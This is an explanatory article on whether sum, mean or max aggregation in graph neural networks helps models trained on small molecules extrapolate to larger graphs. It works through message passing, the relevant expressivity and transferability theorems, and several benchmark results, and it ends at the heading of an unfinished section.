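# Do Built-in Physical Priors Such as Sum Aggregation Help Neural Networks Extrapolate?

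## What aggregation is and what extrapolation asks of it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes graphs as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are connected by edges. A molecule is the usual example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Molecules differ in their number of atoms, but the final layers of the network need an input of fixed length, so the model has to combine a varying number of vectors into one. This operation is called aggregation. Most models use a sum, an average or a maximum, because none of these depends on the order in which the data file lists the atoms.

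A sum grows with the number of atoms while an average does not, so the choice between them matters most when a model trained only on small molecules must predict a property of a large one. Some researchers choose the operation based on the known physics of the problem, others use the same operation for every problem, and others let the network learn its own.

### Message passing on a small molecule

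Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of one procedure, message passing, and most GNNs for molecules now follow it. Each node $v$ carries a vector $h_v$. In every round, each neighbour $u$ contributes a message, the model adds the messages up, and the total goes into an update of $h_v$. After $T$ rounds a readout $R$ turns all the node vectors into a prediction $\hat y$:

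$$m_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_u,h_v,b_{uv}),\qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,m_v),\qquad \hat y=R(\{h_v : v\in G\})$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $b_{uv}$ describes the bond between $u$ and $v$. The message function $M$ and the update function $U$ are learned. They may differ between rounds, but within a round they are the same at every node, so one trained model can run on a graph of any size. After $T$ rounds, a node's vector reflects everything up to $T$ bonds away.

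Ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH, is a simple example. Molecular graphs commonly leave out the hydrogen atoms and record their number as a feature of the atom they are attached to, so ethanol has three nodes in a row: carbon, carbon, oxygen. In this example, each node's vector holds two numbers, the count of attached hydrogens and a 1 if the atom is oxygen or a 0 if not. The nodes start as (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the message is the neighbour's vector and the update adds incoming messages to the node's own vector, the middle carbon receives (3, 0) + (1, 1) = (4, 1) and becomes (6, 1). The end carbon becomes (5, 0) and the oxygen (3, 1). A sum readout gives (14, 2) for the whole molecule, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain feedforward network, would use that pair to predict a property. Real models follow the same steps with learned functions and vectors of, say, 64 numbers.

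This procedure aggregates over each node's neighbours and, at the end, over all nodes. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes neighbour aggregation from this final readout, notes that earlier work typically sums in both places, and argues that replacing the sums may help extrapolation. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) lists the common substitutes: an average, a sum normalised by the number of neighbours, or a coordinate-wise minimum or maximum.

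Neighbour aggregation and the readout respond differently to a larger input. A carbon atom in an ordinary organic molecule has at most four neighbours, so neighbour counts stay within the range seen in training, whatever the size of the molecule. Only the readout combines more vectors than it did in training. In a random graph where every pair of nodes has the same fixed chance of an edge, the number of neighbours also grows with the graph, so both aggregations combine more vectors than in training.

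*GraphUniverse* (2025) used a synthetic graph generator to train networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and test them on graphs of up to 700. On a task with one answer per node, finding the community a node belongs to, accuracy fell by about 2%. On a task with one answer per graph, counting triangles, a network called GIN, which sums over neighbours, did well at the training sizes but failed on the larger graphs. Two architectures with more global components kept their accuracy. GIN's failure is weaker evidence against sum aggregation than it seems, because plain message passing cannot count triangles at all, according to earlier work reported in Jegelka's survey. GIN had probably learned something that correlates with the triangle count at the training sizes.

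### Sum, mean, maximum and norm

Two ethanol molecules side by side can be treated as one graph with six nodes. No atom gains a neighbour, so message passing yields the same three vectors as before, each appearing twice. The readouts are as follows.

| Aggregation | Formula for $N$ vectors | One ethanol | Two ethanols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | $\sum_v h_v$ | (14, 2) | (28, 4) |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_v h_v$ | (4.67, 0.67) | (4.67, 0.67) |
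| Maximum | largest value in each coordinate | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Norm, $c=100$ | $\frac{1}{c}\sum_v h_v$ | (0.14, 0.02) | (0.28, 0.04) |

The norm is the least familiar of the four. In Chemprop, a software package for predicting molecular properties, it is the sum divided by a constant $c$, which is 100 by default. The reason for dividing, according to Chemprop's *Aggregation* guide, is that hidden values train best at around 1, and a plain sum over a large molecule can be far higher. Since $c$ is the same for every molecule, the norm grows with molecule size in proportion to the sum.

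The sum is $N$ times the mean, where $N$ is the count, so the mean loses only the count. A designer could give the network $N$ as an extra input, but the later layers would then have to learn to multiply by it correctly, even for values of $N$ absent from training. The maximum loses more, including how often each value occurs and every value below the largest.

### Built-in priors and kinds of extrapolation

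Choosing a sum because the target is a sum builds in a prior, also called an inductive bias. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) define an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. The bias can come from a prior distribution, a penalty term or, as here, the architecture. They also warn that a mismatched bias can make results worse by constraining the model too strongly or in the wrong way.

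A prior of this sort matters little where data are plentiful, since the data can settle the question. Outside the data it may decide the prediction. Xu and colleagues make "outside" precise. Let $\mathcal D$ be the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that could have turned up in training, and let $\mathcal X$ be the larger set of inputs of interest. For a model $f$, a true function $g$ and a loss $\ell$ such as the squared error, the extrapolation error is

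$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal P}\,[\ell(f(x),g(x))],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a distribution over the inputs in $\mathcal X$ but not in $\mathcal D$. Interpolation is then prediction inside $\mathcal D$.

A competing definition counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, even for new samples from the training distribution. By that standard, nearly every test is extrapolation, so the term no longer distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. Graph size largely avoids this problem because it is a single number. For example, a molecule with 60 atoms is outside the size range of a training set whose largest molecule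 has 30.

Test graphs can differ from the training data in ways other than size. Their feature values can fall outside the training range, as when the edge weights in a road network are ten times larger than in training. Their structure can change while their size stays the same, for instance from trees to graphs with many rings. Molecules can also contain elements or functional groups that the training set lacked. Aggregation is directly relevant to changes in size, and to changes in structure that alter the number of neighbours, but it has little bearing on new elements.

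Extrapolation tests in chemistry can also be easier than they look. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests that each withheld a group of materials, such as all those containing a given element. On one large database, a graph network reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the withheld elements, and boosted decision trees did so for 68%. Li and colleagues found that most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The models failed mainly on a few nonmetals, above all hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The prior that helped was describing each element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, which lets a model treat an unseen element like its neighbours. The main target was energy per atom, which is already divided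 by size, so these results cannot show whether sum or mean aggregation extrapolates better.

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) instead split the data by property value, holding out the molecules with the rarest values. The best model's error on these molecules was on average three times its error on ordinary test molecules. For a property that grows with molecular size, such a split probably mixes a shift in size with other shifts.

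### Overfitting and failure outside the range

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample. Its error is then higher on held-out data from the same source than on the training data, and more data of the same kind usually narrows the gap. Failing outside the training range is a separate problem, which a model can have even when its held-out error is very low.

The alcohols show how. Count CH₃ as 15 units of mass, CH₂ as 14 and OH as 17. A straight-chain alcohol with $N$ non-hydrogen atoms then weighs $14N+4$, and the mean over its atoms is $14+4/N$. The mean has thrown away $N$, but in this family the two end groups give it back: a flexible network can learn to read the size off the small excess over 14, and on held-out molecules of the training sizes it will do well. Between $N=30$ and $N=60$, however, the weight goes from 424 to 844 while the mean moves from 14.13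 to 14.07. The network now has to continue a very steep curve beyond its last data point, and nothing in the held-out score would have warned of it. (In a real network the node vectors are learned, but the difficulty is of this kind.)

A theorem in Jegelka's survey covers the general case. Suppose every graph in the test distribution contains at least one node whose surroundings never occur in training. Then for any regression task that a GNN can solve, there is another GNN, at most three layers deeper, that is perfect on the training distribution but has arbitrarily large error on the test graphs. The theorem proves only that such a network exists, and whether training would find it depends on the priors.

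The usual remedies for overfitting also do much less outside the training range. On the hard materials tests, Li and colleagues found that more training data or longer training improved results only marginally and sometimes made them worse. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three chemical language models with and without pretraining on large collections of molecules. Pretraining cut the error on ordinary test molecules by 12% to 35% but left the error on rare ones practically unchanged. Papers in this field often use "overfitting" for both overfitting and failure to extrapolate, which wrongly suggests that a larger validation set from the same source would reveal either problem.

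### Properties that grow with the molecule and properties that do not

Whether a sum or a mean is the natural choice depends on how the target changes with size. *Physical Pooling Functions in Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Schweidtmann, Rittig and colleagues, 2022) calls a property size-dependent if it scales with the number of atoms in the molecule and size-independent if it does not. Molecular weight, one of its test cases, is size-dependent. Its standard example of a size-independent property is the energy of the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO), the level of the most loosely bound electrons. An aggregation is unphysical when it changes with size in a way that contradicts how the target changes, as a mean does for molecular weight.

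Many papers instead use "extensive" and "intensive", terms from thermodynamics that describe amounts of substance. IUPAC's standard dictionary for chemists defines a quantity as extensive if its magnitude is additive for subsystems (*extensive quantity*, 2025) and intensive if its magnitude is independent of the extent of the system (*intensive quantity*, 2014). Schweidtmann and colleagues point out where these terms mislead. An enthalpy in joules per mole is intensive, because it has the same value for a drop of ethanol as for a litre. Yet the enthalpy of atomisation, the energy needed to break a molecule into its atoms, is also measured in joules per mole, and it rises from ethanol to butanol. A network that predicts it should probably use sum aggregation, because butanol's value is higher due to its additional bonds.

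The term "extensive" also fits molecules only loosely, because a molecule cannot double in size and remain the same molecule, as a litre of liquid can become two litres of the same liquid. Joining two molecules means removing atoms and making a new bond. *Representations of molecules and materials for interpolation of quantum-mechanical simulations* (2020) accordingly calls the total energy of a system of atoms extensive only in a minimal sense, and notes that energies are not additive when atoms move or are added or removed.

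Several properties depend only roughly on molecular size. A nonlinear molecule of $N$ atoms has $3N-6$ ways to vibrate (21 for ethanol, counting hydrogens), and each contributes to the zero-point vibrational energy, the energy of vibration that remains at absolute zero. Adding up atomic contributions therefore suits this property. But vibrations that involve a large part of the molecule become slower as the molecule grows, so the total does not rise in strict proportion to size. The HOMO can be concentrated on one functional group, so that its energy depends little on the rest of the molecule, or spread over a chain of alternating double bonds, in which case its energy changes with chain length at first and then levels off. Chen, Kunkel and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-inspired machine learning of localized intensive properties*, warn that models whose output grows in proportion to the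 system can make large errors on such targets. An average may not suit them either, since it dilutes the contribution of the group that determines the property.

### Three claims about the choice

The simplest claim in the literature is that the sum is generally best. This claim is based on expressive power, since a sum can distinguish inputs that a mean or a maximum merges, as the two ethanol graphs show. *Path-Augmented Graph Transformer Network* (2019) uses the sum for this reason on seven datasets that range from quantum mechanics to biochemistry. A model must be able to distinguish two graphs to predict different values for them, but that ability does not guarantee correct predictions for a graph larger than any in training.

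Others hold that the aggregation should match the target. In *Machine learning of molecular properties*, Gubaev, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2017) sum a learned contribution from each atom and, for intensive quantities, divide the total by the number of atoms. Chemprop's guide recommends the mean for intensive properties and the sum for extensive ones, but adds that the norm usually does better than the plain sum. Schweidtmann and colleagues advise a sum for size-dependent properties, but for size-independent ones they suggest trying sum, mean and maximum and comparing the results. That is sensible because size-independent properties are so varied, but if the held-out molecules are the same sizes as the training molecules, the comparison may pick the wrong aggregation for other sizes.

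The last claim, that a flexible, learned aggregation makes the choice unnecessary, does not hold for set2set or Chemprop's attentive aggregation, whose outputs, like the mean, do not reflect the count $N$. In set2set, a recurrent network goes over the node vectors several times and reweights them each time. Gilmer and colleagues used it and reached the best results of the day on all 13 properties of QM9, a standard set of about 134,000 small molecules. Attentive aggregation is a learned weighted average. In both methods the weights add up to 1, so duplicating the set halves every weight and leaves the output unchanged.

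Schweidtmann and colleagues have a different objection, that the extra freedom requires more data and raises the variance and the risk of overfitting. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecular Mixture Behavior Prediction* (2026) gives them some support. It compared a fixed weighted sum with three learned aggregations for combining the components of a mixture. Average performance was similar, but the fixed sum had the best mean on six of seven tasks, while each learned method fell more than two standard deviations behind the best on at least one task. One of the two test splits went from pure substances to mixtures, so part of the evaluation tested extrapolation in the number of components, though not in the size of the molecules.

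## Proofs about what sum, mean and max can represent on inputs of any size

The preference for sums goes back largely to *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), a study of which neighbourhoods a GNN can tell apart. The feature vectors of a node's neighbours form a multiset, a collection in which the same vector can occur several times. If an aggregation gives the same result for two different multisets, no later layer can separate them.

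Suppose that every neighbour is either red or green. The mean is the same for a node with one red and one green neighbour as for a node with two of each, because half the neighbours are red in both cases. The maximum is the same for one green and one red neighbour as for one green and two red, because the same colours occur in both. The mean separates this second pair, since the share of red rises from a half to two thirds. A sum can separate both pairs.

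A sum can preserve exactly how many neighbours have each feature value. In the proof, the possible feature values are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each neighbour with feature number $z$ adds $N^{-z}$ to the sum, where $N$ is larger than any neighbourhood. The base-$N$ digits of the sum are then the counts. With $N=10$, for example, three neighbours of the first kind and two of the second give 0.32. From this, Xu, Hu and colleagues derived GIN, the summing network from the triangle-counting test, and proved that it can separate any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test separates, which is the most any message-passing network can do. The Weisfeiler-Lehman test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours.

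The experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues fit the theory where its prediction is clearest. In two datasets of Reddit discussions, all nodes had the same feature. Networks that averaged over neighbours did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 50% on two classes and 20% on five, while GIN reached 92.4% and 57.5%. On the other seven datasets, the two were within about six percentage points of each other, and the mean was ahead on one. The researchers suggest that a mean does well when node features are varied and rarely repeat. They also used a mean for the final readout on all five social-network datasets, including Reddit, because it gave better test accuracy, even though their theorem requires a readout that distinguishes different multisets. None of the tests held out larger graphs, and they state that their theory does not directly address generalisation.

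Many later authors nevertheless treated the result as decisive. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021), by Martin Grohe, uses summation throughout and cites the proof as the reason.

### One network for graphs of every size

The code with $N=10$ fails at ten neighbours, because ten neighbours of the second kind add up to 0.10, which is also the code for a single neighbour of the first kind. A larger $N$ avoids this but requires a different network.

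Two years later Grohe was a co-author of the paper that made this objection precise. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, distinguish two notions of expressivity, the range of functions that a type of network can represent. Non-uniform expressivity asks whether, for each graph size, some network computes the function on graphs of that size. The network may change with the size and may even grow exponentially with it. Uniform expressivity asks for one network that works on graphs of all sizes. A class of networks uniformly expresses a function $h$ if for every error $\varepsilon>0$ the class contains a network $f$ such that

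$$|f(G,v)-h(G,v)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every graph } G \text{ and every node } v.$$

The network may depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on the graph. Rosenbluth's dissertation, *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2025), compares a uniform model to an algorithm and a non-uniform one to a lookup table for the finitely many graphs of one size.

The older proof also concerns telling graphs apart, which is easier than computing a given function. After the sum maps two neighbourhoods to 0.32 and 0.33, an MLP still has to turn these numbers into the right answers. An MLP with the common ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. It can fit almost any function on a limited range, but Rosenbluth points out that it cannot approximate even $x^2$ on the whole number line.

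Uniform expressivity is the relevant notion for extrapolation because a model trained on small graphs is one fixed network. If no fixed network can represent the target at all sizes, the trained one must fail at some size, however well the training went. These proofs do not establish the size at which failure begins, which could be much larger than any graph of practical interest.

### Counting neighbours

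Below, a sum network is a GNN that sums over neighbours in every layer. A mean network averages instead, and a max network takes the maximum. All three use ReLU MLPs.

The simplest target is the number of neighbours. In a star graph, a centre node is joined to $k$ leaves. If every node has feature 1, a sum network can return $k$ after one layer. In a mean network, the leaves have the same vector at every layer because they start with the same feature and each has only the centre as a neighbour. The mean of $k$ identical vectors is that same vector, so the output does not depend on $k$. The same is true of max, so neither a mean nor a max network can approximate the count as $k$ grows.

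Mean and max networks also fail at each other's tasks. If the centre has $k$ neighbours with feature 0 and one with feature $b$, which is either 0 or 1, the maximum is $b$ and the mean is $b/(k+1)$. A max network cannot compute the mean because its output does not depend on $k$. A mean network cannot compute the maximum for all $k$ because $b/(k+1)$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows and an MLP has a limited slope. Its outputs for $b=0$ and $b=1$ therefore get closer together, until at least one of them is wrong by almost 0.5.

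### Dividing by the number of neighbours

Sum networks cannot represent some functions that mean and max networks can. Let the centre of the star have feature 0 and each of the $k$ leaves have feature $c$, which can be any positive whole number. The target at the centre is $c$. A mean or max network returns it in one layer. In a sum network, the centre receives $kc$, and it can also obtain $k$ if each leaf contributes a constant 1. Dividing $kc$ by $k$ would give the target, but a ReLU MLP cannot do this division over an unbounded range.

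The proof by Rosenbluth and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any given $k$ and $c$, the output at the centre therefore equals one of a finite list of polynomials in $k$ and $c$.
2. Information about $c$ reaches the centre only through sums over the $k$ leaves. Every term that contains $c$ therefore also contains $k$: the list can include $kc$ or $k^2c$, but never $c$ alone.
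3. Hold $c$ fixed and let $k$ grow. Any polynomial that still varies with $k$ goes to plus or minus infinity, away from $c$. To stay close to $c$, the network has to end up on a constant.
4. The list contains only finitely many constants. For a $c$ that exceeds the largest of them by more than the permitted error, the network fails.

The same argument shows that sum networks cannot approximate any aggregation that returns $a$ when all its inputs equal $a$, including many besides the mean and the maximum. It also extends to the readout. In one family of graphs from the paper, $k^2$ nodes with feature 0 are each joined to all $k$ nodes with feature $c$, and the target for the whole graph is $kc/(k+1)$. A network that averages over neighbours and then over all nodes computes this exactly. A sum network cannot approximate it, whether its readout is a sum or a mean and whatever MLP follows.

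The difficulty remains even when the target is a yes-or-no answer rather than a number that can grow without limit. Rosenbluth shows this with the question of whether a node's feature is greater than the average of its neighbours' features. Mean networks can compute the answer for all graphs with whole-number features, but sum networks cannot.

### Features within a fixed range

If all features lie between 0 and 1, sum networks can approximate every mean network and every max network on graphs of any size. A sum network can approximate the mean without dividing, because the mean of the neighbours' features is below a threshold $s$ exactly when their sum is below $s$ times the number of neighbours, and the network can compute both. Repeating this comparison for a grid of thresholds between 0 and 1 locates the mean to within the grid spacing. No finite grid is enough for unbounded features,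 which is why the two results do not conflict.

For the maximum, the construction splits the range of possible values into slots. With four slots of width 0.25, a neighbour with value 0.6 fills the first two and puts 0.1 into the third, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0). A neighbour with value 0.3 gives (0.25, 0.05, 0, 0). The network sums these slot by slot to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), caps each slot at 0.25, and adds the slots to get 0.6, the correct maximum. With a hundred neighbours at 0.6, the third slot sums to 10 and is capped at 0.25, so the answer becomes 0.75. The error never exceeds one slot width, however many neighbours there are.

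Precision costs size. Approximating one mean or maximum of $d$-dimensional vectors to within $\varepsilon$ takes a network of size on the order of $d/\varepsilon$. To imitate a whole mean or max network of size $S$, Rosenbluth and colleagues need a sum network of size at most

$$O\!\left(S+\frac{d\,m\cdot ad\,\big((2ad)^m-1\big)}{\varepsilon\,(2ad-1)}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of layers, $d$ is now the largest input dimension of any layer, and $a$ is the steepest slope of any of the MLPs. Errors in one layer grow in the next, so the size rises exponentially with depth. For three layers, $d=64$ and $a=1$, the second term is about 200 million divided by $\varepsilon$. This is an upper bound, and whether a much cheaper construction exists is an open question. As it stands, the theorem is little comfort to a designer who needs a mean and has only sums.

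### Targets that need two aggregations, or more than any finite set

Even when all nodes have the same feature, some targets need both a sum and a mean. In one example, a centre node is joined to $k$ intermediate nodes, each of which is joined to the same $c$ outer nodes, and the target at the centre is $c$. A sum in the first layer gives each intermediate node its number of neighbours, which is $c+1$ including the centre. A mean in the second layer passes $c+1$ to the centre, and the MLP subtracts 1. A sum network gets $k(c+1)$ at the centre and has the same division problem as before. A mean network cannot obtain $c$ because it cannot count. To compute the average number of neighbours that a node's neighbours have, a GNN should therefore count first and then average.

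Rosenbluth and colleagues show that even a network that uses every aggregation at once, as some practical architectures do, has limits. On a star with $k$ leaves and a single feature value, any network that combines finitely many sums, means, maxima and similar operations computes a function of $k$ made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Beyond the last breakpoint, this function is a single polynomial. The network therefore cannot compute a function that does not converge to a polynomial as $k$ grows, such as $\sqrt{k}$.

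Other functions do approach a polynomial but coincide with one at only a few consecutive points. For example, $1/k$ approaches zero. For these functions, each architecture has a minimum error that no choice of weights can remove, although a larger architecture may have a smaller minimum. Adding aggregations thus enlarges the set of functions that a network can extrapolate in principle, but the designer still has to know roughly how the target grows.

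### Mean aggregation described in logic

A separate line of work describes networks by the yes-or-no properties of a node that they can recognise. The mean came late to this work, although it is common in practice, partly because one can estimate it from a random sample when a node has millions of neighbours. Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, match each aggregation with a version of modal logic, a formal language for statements about a node's neighbours:

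- A max network can express "some neighbour has property P".
- A mean network can express "at least a fraction $r$ of the neighbours have property P".
- A sum network can express "at least $n$ neighbours have property P".

Each network can also express nested versions of such statements and combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not". If a different network can be used for each graph size, these descriptions are exact. Max networks can then express strictly less than mean networks, which can express strictly less than sum networks.

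When one network must handle graphs of every size, mean aggregation becomes the least expressive of the three. This result covers properties definable in monadic second-order logic, a standard language for graph properties, and assumes that each node is updated by a continuous function, as in nearly all trained networks. As in the star example, one red neighbour among $k$ contributes only $1/k$ to the mean, so its signal fades as $k$ grows. A final threshold can still check whether the mean is above zero, but a continuous function cannot clearly separate arbitrarily small positive means from zero for the next layer. A mean network with continuous updates therefore cannot recognise the property "some neighbour has only red neighbours", although a max network can.

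*How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) allows any update function, including discontinuous ones. Mean networks can then reproduce max networks exactly, using a slot code much like the one above and a step function that turns every positive mean into 1. Sum networks can reproduce mean networks by adding an entry of 1 to each neighbour's vector, summing the vectors, and then having the update divide the result by the total of the extra entries. The order from least to most expressive is again max, mean, sum, but now one network works for all input sizes.

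| Source | What the network computes | Conditions | Result for one network at all sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosenbluth and colleagues | Numbers | ReLU MLPs, unbounded features | None of the three can replace another |
| Rosenbluth and colleagues | Numbers | ReLU MLPs, features from 0 to 1 | Sum can approximate mean and max |
| Schönherr and Lutz | Yes or no | Continuous updates, properties definable in the logic above | mean < max < sum |
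| Hauke and Wałęga | Yes or no | Any update function | max < mean < sum |

The weakness of sum networks thus comes from the MLP that follows the sum, and it disappears if the update can divide. For simple networks, whose updates are a linear map followed by a ReLU, Hauke and Wałęga leave open whether a mean network can recognise anything that a sum network cannot. Their candidate is a test that computes, for each neighbour of a node, the fraction of that neighbour's own neighbours with property P, and checks whether the average of these fractions exceeds a half. The theorem for features between 0 and 1 does not settle the question, because it guarantees only an approximation, which can fall on the wrong side of a half.

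Schönherr and Lutz remark in their conclusion that their results for networks that may change with graph size also hold for a single network if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit, as it does in ordinary organic molecules. This is the most useful result for molecules, because it implies that sums over neighbours are strictly more expressive than means, and means more than maxima, for recognising properties of atoms in molecules of any size. The arguments above against sum networks let the number of neighbours grow without limit, which does not happen in these molecules.

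The readout has no such limit. A mean or maximum readout cannot recover a quantity that grows with the number of identical atoms, for the same reason that it cannot count the leaves of a star. A sum readout can approximate a mean readout to any chosen accuracy if the node vectors stay within a fixed range, because the threshold construction works for atoms as well as neighbours. The sum is therefore the safer readout for molecules in terms of what it can represent, although the MLP after it may have to be large if the target is an average.

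### Representing a function and learning it

All these results concern what a network can represent with the best possible weights. *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024) describes expressivity as a question that comes before any about learning. Rosenbluth likewise says that success requires an architecture that can represent the target and a learning algorithm that finds it. A proof that a network exists establishes only the first condition and doesn't show which of the networks that fit the data gradient descent will find.

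Rosenbluth and colleagues tested how closely what networks learn matches what they can represent. They trained two-layer networks to predict $c$ on the star with leaf features $c$ and on the graph with intermediate and outer nodes. In both cases, the training set consisted of the 10,000 graphs with $k$ and $c$ from 1 to 100, and the test graphs had $k$ and $c$ up to 1,000. They measured the relative error $|\hat y-c|/c$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

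| Task | Aggregation | Relative error on larger graphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star with leaf features $c$ | Mean | Below 0.0001 for all $k$ and $c$ |
| Star with leaf features $c$ | Sum | About 1 at $k=500$ for $c$ up to 100, higher for larger $c$ and $k$ |
| Intermediate and outer nodes | Sum and mean | About 0.1 at $k=500$, slightly more at $k=1{,}000$ |
| Intermediate and outer nodes | Sum | Similar to the sum network on the star |

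The choice of aggregation made a difference of at least four orders of magnitude on the star. This is strong evidence that a matching aggregation can help a network extrapolate. But the tasks were designed so that sums would fail, and the mean network had almost nothing to learn because its aggregation already returns the answer.

The sum network also did worse than the theorems require. In this test $c$ never exceeds 1,000, so dividing the features by 1,000 puts them between 0 and 1. By the threshold construction, a sum network with on the order of a thousand units could then come within 1 of the correct $c$ for every $k$. For $c$ up to 100, a grid of about a hundred thresholds would be enough, yet the trained network was no better than a constant zero at $k=500$. Either the trained networks were too small for such a solution, or training on at most 100 leaves did not produce it.

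The network with both aggregations can compute the exact answer for every $k$ and $c$ by summing in the first layer, averaging in the second, and subtracting 1. However, each layer received both aggregations, so the network had to learn which one to use in each layer. It learned a solution that was good enough for the training sizes, but the error on larger graphs was still about 10% and rose with $k$, even though the answer does not depend on $k$.

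## Proofs about when results from small inputs carry over to large ones

Even a network that can represent the target at every size may learn a function that fits only the training sizes. Another group of proofs therefore gives conditions that guarantee that a network that does well on small inputs will also do well on large ones. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that take sets, graphs and point clouds as input. A network can't be expected to succeed on large inputs unless they resemble the small ones in some way, so the theory begins with a rule for when a large input counts as the same object as a small one.

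### Two rules for enlarging an input

The list (2, 5) can be enlarged by padding it with zeros, which gives (2, 5, 0, 0), or by duplicating every element, which gives (2, 2, 5, 5). Zero-padding makes sense when a zero stands for something absent, such as an ingredient missing from a mixture, while duplication suits a list that is a sample, because it preserves the average, the spread and the share of each value. Duplication can only multiply a list's length, but a list of two elements can still be compared with a list of three by enlarging both to six.

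Each rule needs its own measure of size, or norm, which must not change when the list grows according to the rule:

$$\|x\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}\ \text{for zero-padding},\qquad \|x\|_{\bar p}=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}\ \text{for duplication}.$$

With $p=1$, the norm of (2, 5) is 7 under zero-padding and 3.5 under duplication, however much the list is lengthened. With $p=\infty$, both norms equal the largest absolute value in the list. The distance between two lists is the norm of their difference after they are enlarged to the same length and one is reordered to match the other as closely as possible. With $p=1$, the lists (2, 5) and (2, 2, 5, 6) are 0.25 apart under duplication and 8 apart under zero-padding.

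### Compatibility and continuity

One set of trained weights defines a function $f_n$ for each input size $n$. Let $\varphi_{N,n}$ be the rule that enlarges an input from size $n$ to size $N$. The model is compatible with the rule if it gives the same answer for an input and its enlarged version:

$$f_N(\varphi_{N,n}(x))=f_n(x).$$

Continuity means that similar inputs get similar answers, even if their sizes differ. The version that Levin and colleagues use most is Lipschitz continuity, which requires a single constant $L$ for all sizes $n$ and $m$:

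$$|f_n(x)-f_m(y)|\le L\,d(x,y),$$

where $d$ is the distance described above. They call a model with both properties transferable. If ever larger inputs converge to some limit, such as ever larger samples from one probability distribution, the outputs of a transferable model converge too.

### Which rule each aggregation respects

Levin and colleagues study models of the form $\sigma(\mathrm{Agg}_i\,\rho(x_i))$. An MLP $\rho$ processes each element, the aggregation combines the results, and a second MLP $\sigma$ produces the output. The readout of a GNN followed by an MLP has this form too, with the node vectors as the elements. For the list (2, 5) and $\rho(x)=x$, the aggregations give:

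| Aggregation | (2, 5) | (2, 5, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Like the mean, the maximum is compatible only with duplication, because padding the list (−2, −5) with zeros raises its maximum from −2 to 0.

The sum is compatible with zero-padding exactly when $\rho(0)=0$, because padding from $n$ to $N$ elements turns $\sum_i\rho(x_i)$ into $\sum_i\rho(x_i)+(N-n)\,\rho(0)$. An MLP with bias terms usually violates this condition. If $\rho(0)=0.1$, padding from 20 to 200 elements adds 18 to the sum. Subtracting $\rho(0)$ from every $\rho(x_i)$ removes the extra term.

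Continuity takes only a few lines to prove for the mean. Once two lists have the same length $n$,

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\rho(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_i\rho(y_i)\Big|\le\frac1n\sum_i|\rho(x_i)-\rho(y_i)|\le L_\rho\,\frac1n\sum_i|x_i-y_i|,$$

where $L_\rho$ is the steepest slope of $\rho$. The second MLP multiplies the difference by at most its own steepest slope $L_\sigma$, so the whole model has the constant $L=L_\rho L_\sigma$ at every size.

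The same argument fails for the maximum. A list with a single 1 and $n-1$ zeros is at distance $1/n$ from a list of zeros (with $p=1$), yet its maximum is larger by 1 however long the list is. The maximum is continuous only with $p=\infty$, where a single deviating element counts in full. The full conditions, for MLPs with bounded slope such as ReLU networks, are:

| Aggregation | Zero-padding | Duplication |
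| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Transferable with $p=1$ if $\rho(0)=0$ | Incompatible |
| Mean | Incompatible | Transferable for every $p$ |
| Maximum | Incompatible | Compatible, but transferable only with $p=\infty$ |

Levin and colleagues checked the duplication column with $p=1$ by giving untrained networks ever larger samples from a normal distribution. The mean network's output settled at the predicted limit, with an error that shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The sum and max networks' outputs grew without limit. The max network's output grew because larger samples from a normal distribution contain more extreme values, and it would have settled if the values had come from a bounded range.

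### The bound for larger inputs

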